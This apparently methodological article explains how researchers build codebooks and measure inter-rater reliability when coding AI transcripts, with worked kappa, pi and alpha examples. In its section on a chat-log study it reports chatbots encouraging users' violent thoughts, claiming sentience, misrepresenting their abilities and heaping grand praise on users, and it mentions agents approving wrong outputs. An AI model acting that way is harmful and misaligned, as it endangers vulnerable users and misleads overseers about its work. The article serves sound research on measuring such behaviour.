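# Codebooks and inter-rater reliability in the analysis of AI model transcripts

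## What is coding an AI transcript, and why compare coders?

Coding, in the social sciences, means sorting pieces of text into named categories to count and compare them. The practice comes from content analysis, a method developed in the first half of the twentieth century by researchers studying newspapers, films and wartime propaganda. Franzosi, in *Content Analysis*, traces the method's name to 1940. Bernard Berelson, who wrote its first general textbook in 1952, defined it as the "objective, systematic, and quantitative description of the manifest content of communication", where manifest content means what is on the surface of a text. Researchers now apply the method to AI models. They collect what a model wrote to its users, or the reasoning it wrote while working toward an answer, and sort the text by the values it expresses or the kinds of reason it gives. A person or another model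 has to read each piece and decide which category fits, so the results depend partly on the reader.

In an invented exchange, a user writes: "I have a permanent job at an insurance firm and eight months of savings. I want to quit and open a bicycle repair shop. Should I?" The assistant replies: "That is your decision, and wanting work you care about is a good reason to consider it. But I would not resign yet. Eight months of savings is not much for a new shop, so I would do repairs at weekends first and see whether customers come back. If they do, and you still want to leave, I would resign then."

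Two readers, Ruth and Owen, each write down the main value in the reply. Ruth writes "respect for autonomy", because the reply opens by handing the decision back to the user and ends by telling them to go if they still want to. Owen writes "financial caution", because the only concrete advice is to keep the job for now and test the market. Neither has misread the reply. The same problem arises in real conversations. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), which catalogues values in conversations with Anthropic's Claude models, opens with a student who asks for career advice. Any answer has to weigh financial security against personal fulfilment and family expectations.

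### Units, codes and coders

A transcript is the recorded text of an exchange with a model, or of a model's work on a task, even if no user appears after the opening instruction. A code is a named category that a reader can assign to a piece of text, such as "financial caution". People who assign codes, like Ruth and Owen, are coders. A coder can also be a large language model that a researcher has prompted to apply the codes (an LLM coder). A codebook is the document that guides coders. The encyclopedia article *Content Analysis* divides such a document into two parts: the list of codes, and instructions that define each code and specify what in the text counts as evidence for it. Ruth and Owen had no codebook, which partly explains their trouble.

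They also never agreed on how much text a label should cover, which is called the unit of analysis. Here they labeled the whole reply. If they had labeled each sentence separately, they would probably have agreed that the first respects the user's autonomy and the second urges caution. According to the encyclopedia article, small units allow sharper rules and make decisions easier. A researcher can also add up the labels afterwards to describe the whole. But a small unit can be hard to understand without its context. For example, "If they do, and you still want to go, then go" means little to a coder who has not seen the sentence before it. Early content analysts therefore distinguished the recording unit, which gets the label, from the context unit, which the coder may read before deciding.

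Coding schemes also differ in how many labels a unit may receive. Ruth and Owen each had to choose one value, which is single-label coding. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) also used it in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, where they asked people for the most prominent value in each short Russian text. A forced choice identifies the dominant value in a text, but two coders who see the same two values will disagree if they rank them differently. Under multi-label coding, a unit may receive several codes or none, so Ruth and Owen could both have chosen both values. Huang and colleagues used this method and found an average of about four values per conversation. But coders must then decide how strongly a value such as caution has to appear before they code it.

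A codebook can use an ordered scale for questions of degree. A coder might rate the caution in a reply from 0 (none) to 3 (the main message). In the worked example in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007), five coders read 40 newspaper articles about an election and rated whether the tone made the challenger look like a sure loser (0), somewhat competitive (1), competitive (2) or a likely winner (3). Most of their disagreements were by only one step. A method that treated a 2 against a 3 the same as a 0 against a 3 would ignore how close the first two ratings were. Unordered codes such as "autonomy" and "caution" have no steps between them, so two coders' labels either match or don't.

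### What a label describes

"Financial caution" is an expressed value, meaning a consideration about what is good or worth protecting that a reader can find stated or shown in the reply. A reasoning category describes the kind of reason the reply gives. The repair-shop reply supports its caution with a consequence, that the money may run out. Another reply could urge the same caution by citing a rule, such as never resigning without a year's income in the bank. The two replies express the same value but belong in different reasoning categories, so if a codebook doesn't separate values from reasoning, its coders will have to guess which to record.

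Neither kind of label describes what goes on inside the model. Huang and colleagues define a value as a normative consideration that "appears to influence" a response, and they judge it from observable replies. The word "appears" is appropriate because a coder sees only the text, which can change while the model stays the same.

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave a range of models 640 versions of a trolley problem. Each version forced a choice between two groups of people in the path of a self-driving car. An LLM coder then sorted the models' stated reasons into 16 codes. Half of the codes belong to consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and half to deontology, which judges them by duties and rules. When the models reasoned before choosing, their reasons tended towards deontology. When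 they chose first and explained afterwards, their reasons tended towards consequentialism. A researcher who coded only the later explanations would therefore have reached the opposite conclusion about the same models.

A model's stated reasons can also fail to match the choice they are meant to support. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) sorted more than 600 answers from 13 models by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, an ordered scale that runs from avoiding punishment to universal ethical principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the answers. Reasons and choices mostly matched, but some models gave top-stage justifications for choices that fitted stage 3 or 4 better. Kasat and colleagues suspect that training has taught models the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development behind it. The stage labels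 alone can't establish this, and Kasat and colleagues accept that behaviour alone can't settle whether a model reasons morally.

A codebook can distinguish reasons that a model only mentions from reasons that it appears to act on. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), an LLM coder read the reasoning that a model wrote before each answer and marked every possible reason as not mentioned, mentioned but not acted on, or mentioned and acted on. These labels are more detailed than "mentioned" alone, but they are still judgements about text, because the coder decides whether the model acted on a reason only by reading that written reasoning.

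### Where the codes come from

Ruth and Owen made up their codes while reading. Researchers call this inductive coding because the categories come from the data. In deductive coding, the researcher takes the categories from a theory and looks for them in the text. The political scientist Harold Lasswell, whose wartime group did much to establish content analysis, insisted that every category follow from a theory of politics. But according to Franzosi, most schemes now come from reading, drafting categories, trying to fit texts into them and revising until most texts fit. Franzosi also warns that the propaganda researchers' careful schemes are of little use for studying other subjects, such as gender bias in advertisements.

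The trade-off is much the same for AI transcripts. Inductive codes stay close to what models write, but two teams may end up with lists that can't be matched. Deductive codes let a researcher compare models with people or with earlier studies, but they may miss whatever the theory left out. Many projects mix the two. Samway and colleagues derived 16 codes inductively by reading about 100 model responses, then grouped them under two long-established ethical theories. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026) describes a similar hybrid for 17,407 chatbot messages, with the codebook frozen before most of the labelling began. Without a freeze, the same label could mean different things for early and late messages.

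A codebook for values could borrow from *Basic Human Values*, in which the psychologist Shalom Schwartz sorts human values into ten by the goal behind each: self-direction (independent thought and choice), stimulation (novelty and challenge), hedonism (pleasure), achievement (success by social standards), power (status and control), security (safety and stability), conformity (restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms), tradition (respect for inherited customs), benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself) and universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature). Schwartz arranges the ten in a circle in this order, with universalism next to self-direction. Neighbouring values have compatible motives, so someone who pursues achievement can easily pursue power as well. Values far apart on the circle tend to conflict. Schwartz reports support for this structure in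 samples from 67 nations. A later version of the theory, which Vecchione, Davidov and colleagues helped to write, divides the same circle into 19 values.

On Schwartz's circle, Ruth's label falls under self-direction and Owen's under security, which Schwartz treats as opposing values. Their disagreement is therefore wider than one over whether a reply shows benevolence or universalism. Schwartz designed the circle to describe the motives of people, whose values are closely tied to emotion. A researcher can use his ten value names to sort AI replies without implying that a model has such motives.

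### Reliability and validity

Labels are unreliable if a second coder, or the same coder a month later, would assign different ones. Even perfectly reliable labels can be invalid, meaning that they capture something other than what the researcher claims.

Keyword counting shows that a coding method can be reliable without being valid. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) describes searching a model's written reasoning for words from lists attached to five moral frameworks, such as "net benefit" for utilitarianism and "duty" or "dignity" for deontology. Anyone who runs the search twice gets identical labels, so the method is perfectly reliable. Yet the paper acknowledges that a text which mentions "utilitarian" once and otherwise reasons in deontological terms will be labelled utilitarian. The search also misses moral reasoning in plain language, such as the repair-shop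 reply, which weighs consequences without using any word from the utilitarian list.

Agreement alone does not close this gap, even among more capable coders. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), three LLM coders labelled students' written answers without seeing one another's output and assigned identical sets of codes in 445 of 756 cases. The paper treats such agreement as evidence that the machine coding is reliable, but leaves open whether people would judge the answers the same way.

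Reliability can fail on its own when two coders both report the correct total but disagree about which replies count. Suppose that 30 of 100 replies really are cautious. Ruth misses ten of them and marks ten others by mistake, so she reports 30. Owen makes the same number of each mistake on a different twenty replies, so he also reports 30, yet the two disagree about 40 of the 100 replies. The total is right only because each coder's errors happen to cancel out, and the individual labels are a poor guide to which replies are cautious. Any further question, such as whether the model is more cautious about money than about health, would depend on those labels. In practice, nobody has the true answers, so nobody would know that the total was right. Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002), in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, state the usual rule that reliability does not ensure validity,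 but without it researchers cannot treat their data as valid.

### Why one coder is not enough

Suppose a study reports that a model expresses caution in 30% of its replies. If Owen coded the 200 replies, he may have counted the 60 that mention savings or suggest a trial run. Ruth might count only replies that advise the user to wait, which would give her 24 of the same 200, or 12%. Unless a second person codes the replies, a reader sees only one percentage and has no reason to suspect that another coder would have reached a different one.

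Real coders differ about as much as this invented pair, even with a guide. Chetvergov and colleagues gave their coders definitions and examples of Schwartz's ten values, and two coders labeled each of 1,000 texts. The two chose the same value for 62.4% of the texts. These texts were probably clearer than a random sample, because each was included only if two language models had already agreed on its value.

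In a 1942 passage quoted by Franzosi, Lasswell criticised researchers who describe a text without stating their criteria and do not check their judgements against those of other trained people "to reduce the effect of whim and caprice". His circle wanted researchers to make their criteria explicit, train their coders intensively, always calculate how far those coders agree, and consider that agreement when deciding whether to adopt a coding scheme. Edgar Dale's 1932 study of motion pictures had already tested whether trained workers would classify films uniformly, and he found that they did. Franzosi remarks drily that when researchers report agreement, they routinely find it to be high.

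The check only works if the coders work separately. If Ruth and Owen had talked before writing down their labels, they might well have settled on one label, and their agreement would have reflected which of them argued better. Hayes and Krippendorff ask whether the data reflect the quirks of particular people or properties of the text that others could also agree on. To find out, they require that coders follow the same instructions, label the units separately, and be ordinary enough that another team could find people like them. For a similar reason, some methodologists object to researchers coding their own material, since an author's agreement with a close colleague is weak evidence that a stranger could apply the scheme. Even in double-coding, where two or more coders label the same units independently, some labels match by chance, so statisticians have devised coefficients that correct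 for this.

This check matters more for values and reasons than for most material. Lasswell's group told coders to keep to the surface of a text and avoid hidden meanings, because those call for interpretation. Owen had to infer "caution" in the repair-shop reply, since the word does not appear there. Lombard and colleagues cite the argument that it is more important to show that coders agree when coding depends on such inferences. Researchers were slow to start reporting agreement. In a survey that Lombard and colleagues cite, of 486 content analyses in one journalism journal, the share that reported any figure for agreement between coders rose from 50% in 1971–75 to 71.7% in 1991–95. Even in the later period, more than a quarter of the studies gave readers no way to tell how much of a result came from the coder.

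## How is a codebook built?

Ruth and Owen disagreed about the repair-shop reply partly because each had made up categories alone. Suppose they now have 2,000 replies in which an assistant advises people about work, money and health, and they want to know how often the assistant respects the user's autonomy and how often it urges caution. To count either, they need a shared codebook. They have to draft it, try it on a few replies, rewrite it where it fails, and then show that it works on replies they have never discussed.

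### From open reading to a list of codes

Ruth and Owen first choose the whole reply as their unit of analysis, because they want to count replies. They also decide how much of the conversation a coder may read before labelling. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) gave their coders one message to label, along with the three messages before it. A fixed window gives every coder the same amount of context, but it leaves out anything the user revealed earlier.

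Researchers sometimes have to prepare the units before coding them. *AI-Assisted Help-Seeking Trajectories in Programming Education from an SRL-Informed Perspective* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what students in a Python course asked an AI tutor, and its unit is one student prompt about one programming task. The researchers dropped prompts that were unrelated to the course or sent outside the exercise period, which reduced the sample from 3,649 prompts to 1,290. Their percentages therefore describe only help with exercises.

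Ruth and Owen next read perhaps 100 replies without a list and note every value they see. The sample should cover all three topics, because a list built only from career advice will have no code for "see a doctor". Many teams stop reading when new texts no longer suggest new codes, a point that qualitative researchers call saturation.

The notes will contain far too many codes. Two draft codes should be merged if coders can't tell them apart, or if no question in the study depends on the difference. Coders would probably struggle to distinguish "lets the user choose" from "treats the user as an adult", for example. A code should be split if it covers replies that the analysis has to separate. A single code for caution would hide any difference between advice to keep one's savings and advice to get a lump examined. But every extra code adds a distinction that coders can get wrong, and a rare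 code gives them few examples to practise on. The rarest of the ten codes that Ma and colleagues used, a request for an example, applied to three of 1,290 prompts.

Codes taken from a theory also need to be adapted to the material. In *Locating acts of mechanistic reasoning in student team conversations*, Gili, Nistala and colleagues (2026) looked for talk in which engineering students explained an outcome through the parts of a system and what those parts do. They took seven codes from an existing framework and adapted them to each of the six problems the students discussed. One code, "identify entities", covers the things that interact to produce the phenomenon. For a problem about making snow at a ski resort, the codebook entry lists air, water, snow and ice and quotes a student who mentions two of them. A codebook for AI reasoning could adapt "appeal to consequences" in the same way,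 with running out of savings as the example for career advice and side effects as the example for health advice.

The framework that Gili and colleagues used also applies regardless of whether a student's explanation is correct. Any codebook for reasons has to specify whether labels depend on correctness, or one coder will withhold a label from a bad argument while another assigns it.

### What an entry contains

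A one-line definition is enough for clear cases, but most disagreements between coders are about unclear ones. An entry therefore needs inclusion rules, which specify what evidence is enough, and exclusion rules, which rule out texts that only look similar. Ruth and Owen might write the following entry for Ruth's label.

| Part | Text of the entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Respect for the user's autonomy |
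| Unit and context | Label the assistant's whole reply. Use earlier messages only to understand it. |
| Definition | The reply treats a decision about the user's own life as one for the user to make. |
| Include | Replies that tell the user the choice is theirs, that offer options and ask the user to choose by their own priorities, or that accept a choice after advising against it. |
| Exclude | Questions about the format of an answer. Polite closings such as "let me know what you think". Respect for the choices of someone other than the user. Text that the assistant drafts for the user to send to another person. |
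| Positive example | "I would not take the loan, but you know what the house means to you, and the choice is yours." |
| Negative example | "Would you like the budget by month or by quarter?" Reason: the user is choosing a format, not making a decision about their life. |
| Borderline example | "Here are three reasons to move and three reasons to stay." Ruling: do not apply the code, because a balanced list can come from uncertainty as easily as from respect. Apply it if the reply also asks the user to weigh the reasons. |
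| When two codes fit | Apply both if different words in the reply support each. If the study allows only one code per reply, choose the value that the concrete advice serves. |

The exclusion for drafted text follows a rule that Moore and colleagues repeat throughout their codebook. They count a poem the assistant writes to the user, but not one it drafts for the user to send to someone else. Without this rule, a coder might attribute to the assistant every sentiment in a resignation letter it wrote on request. Many of their negative examples also include a reason, as the one in the table does. Without the reason, a coder might conclude from the budget question that questions never count.

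Another team could reasonably rule the opposite way on the borderline example. That team would count more of the same 2,000 replies as respecting autonomy, so readers need to see each team's codebook entry to interpret its percentage.

Under the rule in the last row, the repair-shop reply gets both codes. If Ruth and Owen could assign only one, they would choose Owen's, because the concrete advice is cautious. Some codebooks need a looser rule because the same words can support two codes. For example, Gili and colleagues use one student's remark about air and water mixing to illustrate both identifying entities and identifying how entities are arranged.

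### Piloting, revising and testing

Ruth and Owen now each code the same 50 replies without talking and compare the results. The codebook can stay as it is if Owen overlooked a sentence, but if both read the reply carefully and applied the same entry differently, they revise the entry. They pilot the revised codebook on other replies and repeat this until disagreements stop leading to changes. Then they freeze the codebook by giving it a version number and making no more edits. They test the frozen version on a fresh sample and use it to recode any replies they coded under an earlier version.

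The test needs fresh replies because the pilot replies have become too easy. Suppose Ruth and Owen disagreed about 15 of their 50 replies, discussed all 15, and coded the same 50 again. They would now agree on nearly all of them, even with an unchanged codebook, because they would remember what they had decided. Two new coders using the revised codebook would also find those 50 easier than others, since Ruth and Owen wrote the new rules to fit them. For example, a rule that any mention of savings counts as financial caution settles the repair-shop reply but doesn't help with a reply about selling a house. Most of the 2,000 replies have not been discussed, so readers need to know how well coders agree on undiscussed replies.

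If the test goes badly, they can revise the codebook again, but they need a new sample for the next test because the failed one has become pilot material. They should also report every round, because publishing only the best figure from several tests partly selects for a lucky sample.

Agreement between coders can rise sharply after one revision of a codebook, as it did in a study of interviews with people. In *Graphing the Everyday*, Jayasiriwardene, Mountford and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people how well a voice assistant had recorded their daily routines, and divided the answers into 221 units, each a single evaluative statement. Two of the researchers drafted 27 codes, each with a definition, inclusion and exclusion criteria and an example. They independently coded 20% of the units and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.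 They concluded that several boundaries between codes were unclear, discussed every disagreement and clarified the definitions and criteria. On a separate 10% of the units, kappa was 0.71. One of them then coded the rest, and the other audited a random 29%, with a kappa of 0.79.

Because the second set of units was new, memory of particular statements can't explain the rise to 0.71. But the same two people coded both sets, and their discussion may have given them an understanding that they never wrote down. A third coder who had only the document could have tested that. The sample was also tiny. Ten percent of 221 is about 22 statements for 27 codes, so many codes can hardly have come up more than once. The 0.79 comes from an audit, which is a weaker check than double-coding if the auditor can see the existing labels.

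Ma and colleagues used separate sets of prompts from the start to draft, pilot and test their codebook. Two researchers read about 30% of the prompts together to draft codes, independently coded another 5% as a pilot, and tested the refined codebook on a further 10%. They agreed on 92.7% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.88. But there were only three requests for an example, and a 10% sample would most likely contain none of them, so the overall agreement doesn't show whether that code was reliable. To test a rare code, a team has to add units that are likely to contain it.

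After a successful test, Ruth and Owen can divide the remaining replies between them. Their understanding of a code may still shift, which researchers call drift. After 500 replies full of stern warnings, Owen may stop noticing mild ones. He and Ruth can catch this by double-coding a small random share of the replies throughout, or by mixing replies they coded in the first week into later batches. An LLM coder can also change if the provider updates the model without changing its name, so a researcher should rerun a fixed set of replies after any update. If labels have drifted, the team recodes the affected batch without changing the frozen codebook.

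### A codebook for 391,562 messages

Moore and colleagues collected chat logs from 19 users who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, far more than people could read closely. The study's codes describe behaviour such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient or a user expressing romantic interest in it.

Five of the researchers began by reading the same three complete logs, the only ones they had at the time. They combined themes from the logs with themes from psychiatry, including clinical questionnaires and the diagnostic criteria for psychosis, and a psychiatrist on the team guided the refinement. They chose codes based on the behaviour's potential harm and frequency, and cut the initial 53 codes to 28. Each entry has up to 12 positive and negative examples, with reasons they do or don't fit. In three rounds of revision, people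 and an LLM coded the same messages, and the team rewrote entries where the two disagreed, so the final wording was fitted to the LLM as well as to people.

The LLM coder, a version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, then scored every message on each code from 0 (no match) to 10 (perfect match). For most codes, a score of 7 or higher counted as a match, but Moore and colleagues required at least a 9 for codes about self-harm and violence and for a few others, to reduce false alarms.

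To validate the labels, the researchers took 20 messages for each of the 28 codes, ten that the model had marked as matches and ten chosen at random, for a total of 560. Three of seven human coders judged each message without seeing the model's label. Agreement among the coders, by Fleiss' kappa (a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two coders), was 0.613. Cohen's kappa between the model and the human majority was 0.566, and the two gave the same label in 77.9% of cases. The messages came from the same 19 users as those used to build the codebook, so the test doesn't show how well the codes would work on other people's conversations. The human coders were also co-authors who already knew the codebook.

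The model's errors were mostly from applying codes too often. It applied a code 116 times where the human majority did not, and missed only eight cases where the majority did. In the random half of the sample, which better represents the full logs, the model marked 49 of 280 messages and the human majority marked 25. A count across all codes based on the model's labels would have been about twice the human count.

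Moore and colleagues drew ten messages per code that the model had marked for the sample. In the final figures, however, four codes have fewer than ten messages marked by the model, and one of these, dismissing counterevidence, has none. The researchers seem to have raised the required score for these four codes after drawing the sample. If they chose the new scores by looking at the same 560 messages, the agreement figures for these codes are somewhat too high, for the same reason that pilot replies make a poor test.

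The averages also conceal very large differences between codes:

| Code | Agreement among people (Fleiss' kappa) | Model and human majority (Cohen's kappa) | Model's matches that the majority confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| User expresses isolation | 0.933 | 0.900 | 9 of 10 |
| Chatbot implies or claims sentience | 0.792 | 0.886 | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot facilitates violence | 0.880 | 0.300 | 3 of 10 |
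| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 0.384 | 0.250 | 5 of 14 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance | 0.167 | 0.237 | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot expresses platonic affinity | 0.111 | 0.028 | 1 of 6 |

With 20 messages per code, one or two different judgements would noticeably change any of these figures. The paper also gives different numbers for misrepresented abilities in its discussion of limitations (0.08 for the model and 0.45 for people). But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too wide to be explained by small samples alone.

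The weak codes need different repairs. Human coders agreed almost perfectly about which messages facilitate violence, so the entry is clear enough to people, but the model applies it too freely. A better prompt might help, or a person could check every match. One of the paper's starkest results, that chatbots encouraged users' violent thoughts in a third of cases (the paper also gives 17%), depends on this code. For grand significance, the human coders could not agree, and all three applied the code to none of the same 20 messages. The entry covers claims of historical, cosmic or spiritual importance but excludes ordinary encouragement, a distinction that is hard to draw in conversations full of extravagant praise. Moore and colleagues report this code for 37.5% of chatbot messages, but changing the model would not make that figure dependable while people disagree about what it counts.

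For the two most sensitive codes, two of the researchers read every message the model had marked. They confirmed suicidal thoughts in 69 of 81 messages and violent thoughts in 82 of 133, and used only the confirmed messages. This removed false alarms but could not recover messages the model had missed. Moore and colleagues recommend their tool only for broad statistics or as a filter before human coding, which seems right given these results.

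### What happens when other teams use the codes

A codebook faces a harder test when other people apply it, because its writers already know what they meant. Cemri and colleagues published the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) in 2025 to classify how groups of LLM agents fail at a shared task. They used grounded theory, in which researchers build categories from the data and keep comparing them with new cases. Six expert coders worked through 200 transcripts from seven software frameworks. The transcripts averaged more than 15,000 lines each. The coders identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and faults in checking the result. Three coders independently labelled 15 transcripts and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. This is high, but 15 transcripts can't contain many instances of each of the 14 codes.

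In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) later derived four broader codes from the most common MAST patterns, such as repeating earlier steps without progress. Their coders all had a background in software engineering and practised on examples first. Three of them independently coded 536 failed runs, mostly of web tasks. They could assign several codes to a run but had to name one as primary, and Fleiss' kappa for that primary code was 0.62. They also picked the earliest step at which someone could have intervened, and all three picked the same step in 73.88% of runs.

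The 0.88 and the 0.62 come from different coefficients, tasks and codes, and having to name one primary failure creates disagreements that multi-label coding avoids. The drop therefore doesn't show that MAST is worse than Cemri and colleagues thought. But Luan and colleagues tested their codes on many more transcripts, so a new team would be wise to expect agreement closer to 0.62.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) took the MAST codes further from their original use by applying them to successful runs as well as failed ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, the code for incorrect verification, where an agent approves a wrong output, applied to 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. The code separates failed runs from successful ones to some degree, but a researcher can't treat it as proof that a run failed.

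*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) kept the MAST definitions and scoring rubric but gave its LLM coder a new prompt, so the original agreement figures do not apply to its labels. The material used to build a codebook can also limit its use. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers newer codes based only on multi-round conversations that ended in wrong answers, so a team with successful or single-round conversations would have to test those codes again.

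### What to release

A team should publish its full codebook entries, including the rulings on borderline cases, because new coders who have only the name of each code and a line about it must decide again where each code applies. The release should also give the rule for dividing text into units, the context that coders saw, and the number of codes a unit may receive. It should describe where the transcripts came from and which ones the team left out.

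The release should include a separate agreement figure for each code, the number of units each figure is based on, and a description of the coders and their training. The most useful evidence is the coders' original independent labels. Luan and colleagues release these with the final labels, the coders' reasons and the transcripts, so anyone can recalculate agreement or look up what the coders disagreed about. Privacy sometimes prevents this. Moore and colleagues released their codes and coding tool but are withholding the full chat logs, which contain traumatic material from the lives of identifiable people. Another team can apply the codes to its own logs but can't recode the originals. Invented practice messages with an answer key would be a partial substitute.

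If an LLM did the coding, the release also needs the exact model version, the prompt, the settings and the score that counted as a match. In *MAESTRO* (2026), three further LLM coders received the same system outputs, correct answers and failure definitions but still disagreed about the finer categories of failure. Even the same model may label some messages differently on a second run if, as in Moore and colleagues' study, it runs at a default temperature that allows some randomness. A new team should double-code a sample of its own transcripts before relying on someone else's codebook, because the published kappa measures only how well the original coders agreed on their own material.

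## How is agreement between coders calculated?

Ruth and Owen have frozen their codebook and drawn a new sample of 200 replies. Working separately, they judge whether each reply shows respect for the user's autonomy.

| | Owen: yes | Owen: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth: yes | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Ruth: no | 10 | 130 | 140 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

They gave the same answer for 40 + 130 = 170 replies, so their percent agreement is 170/200 = 0.85. But both of them say no most of the time, so they would agree on many replies even if they answered without reading them. Chance agreement also depends on the number of codes. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out that coders who choose at random agree on half of all units when there are two codes, but on only a third when there are three. Percent agreement therefore can't be compared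 directly between codebooks.

Statisticians estimate how much agreement chance alone would produce, then measure how far the coders exceeded it. Their coefficients differ mainly in how they define chance agreement.

### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa for nominal (unordered) codes in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales* (1960).

Ruth said yes to 60 of the 200 replies, a rate of 0.30, and Owen to 50, a rate of 0.25. If their answers had nothing to do with each other, both would say yes to 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 of the replies, or 15 of them. Both would say no to 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525, or 105. Chance agreement, written p_e, is the sum of the two, 0.60. Observed agreement, p_o, is 0.85. Kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

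kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625

The same calculation can be done with numbers of replies. Ruth and Owen would be expected to agree on 120 replies by chance, and they could agree on at most 80 more. They agreed on 50 more, so kappa is 50/80, or 0.625. A kappa below 0 means that coders agree less often than expected by chance.

The chance model treats each coder as drawing answers from a bag without looking at the reply. In Ruth's bag, 30% of the slips are marked yes, and in Owen's, 25%. Nobody thinks coders really work this way, and critics have attacked the assumption that the two draws are independent. The model only sets the level of agreement that counts as zero, and a different zero point would give a different result. The older coefficient S, for example, treats all codes as equally likely, which puts chance agreement here at 0.50 and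 the result at 0.70. Artstein and Poesio object that a researcher could raise S just by adding codes that nobody uses. Kappa avoids this by taking the rates from the coders' own answers.

With more than two codes, the formula stays the same, and chance agreement is summed over all the codes. If Ruth and Owen had reached 85% agreement on ten equally common codes, chance agreement would be only 0.10 and kappa would be 0.83. The formula also assumes that each unit receives exactly one label. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) identifies this assumption in most of the common coefficients. Ruth and Owen's codebook allows several codes per reply, but they satisfy the assumption by treating each code as a separate yes-or-no question with its own kappa.

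### Scott's pi and Krippendorff's alpha

Pi is five years older than kappa. William Scott introduced it in *Reliability of Content Analysis* (1955), and it uses the same formula with one shared bag. Ruth and Owen gave 400 answers between them, of which 60 + 50 = 110 were yes. The shared rate is 0.275 for yes and 0.725 for no, so chance agreement is 0.275² + 0.725² = 0.60125:

pi = (0.85 − 0.60125) / (1 − 0.60125) = 0.624

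Klaus Krippendorff, a specialist in content analysis, developed alpha, which starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the disagreement observed between the coders, here 30/200 = 0.15. D_e is the disagreement expected by chance, which is the probability that two answers drawn at random from all 400, without replacement, differ. This is 2 × 110 × 290 / (400 × 399) = 0.3997, so alpha is 1 − 0.15/0.3997 = 0.625.

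Pi and alpha both estimate chance agreement by drawing two labels at random from all the labels the coders assigned, but pi returns the first label before drawing the second, and alpha does not. The difference hardly matters with 400 labels, but it does with 20. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two coders agree on six of ten yes-or-no items. Alpha is 0.095, while pi on the same labels would be 0.048. Both are very low, but the example shows how much the correction for sample size can change a result from a tiny pilot.

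Kappa differs from the other two when one coder says yes much more often than the other. Ruth and Owen's rates are close, so all three coefficients are about 0.62. In another example with 200 replies, both coders say yes to 40, both say no to 100, and they disagree about 60. If each says yes to half of the disputed replies, all three coefficients are 0.34. If Ruth says yes to all 60, she has 100 yeses and Owen has 40. Chance agreement for kappa falls from 0.545 to 0.50, so kappa rises to 0.40. Pi and alpha stay at 0.34 because the shared bag has the same contents.

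For two coders with complete, unordered labels, alpha is close to Scott's pi, and it matches Cohen's kappa only when the coders use the codes at similar rates. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a recent guide to choosing coefficients, describes alpha as mathematically equivalent to kappa whenever two coders' labels are complete and unordered, but the lopsided table is a counterexample.

Kappa improves when the coders become more different. Artstein and Poesio argue that pi and kappa are suited to different questions. Ruth and Owen plan to divide the remaining replies between them. If Ruth is generous and Owen strict, her labels will show more respect for autonomy than his, even if the replies are equally respectful. Pi and alpha count that difference in full, while kappa discounts part of it by including it in the estimate of chance agreement. Artstein and Poesio therefore recommend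 pi and alpha for testing whether other coders could reproduce the labels. They see a use for kappa in judging the labels on which two coders agree, because a yes from both a generous coder and a strict one deserves more confidence than a yes from two generous coders.

The choice between pi and kappa seldom changes a conclusion. Artstein and Poesio had to experiment a lot to construct a table on which the two fell on opposite sides of 0.80, and the values were still only 0.7995 and 0.8013. The difference also shrinks as the number of coders grows. In one of their studies, with 18 coders, alpha and a version of it that used each coder's own rates never differed beyond the third decimal place.

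### Three or more coders

With three coders, a reply can have partial agreement. Joseph Fleiss's solution, in *Measuring Nominal Scale Agreement Among Many Raters* (1971), was to count pairs. Three coders form three pairs, and agreement on a reply is the share of those pairs that match. Here are four replies:

| Reply | Yes votes | No votes | Matching pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 1.000 |
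| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 of 3 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 of 3 | 0.333 |

Mean agreement is 0.667. Six of the 12 votes are yes, so chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5:

Fleiss' kappa = (0.667 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.333

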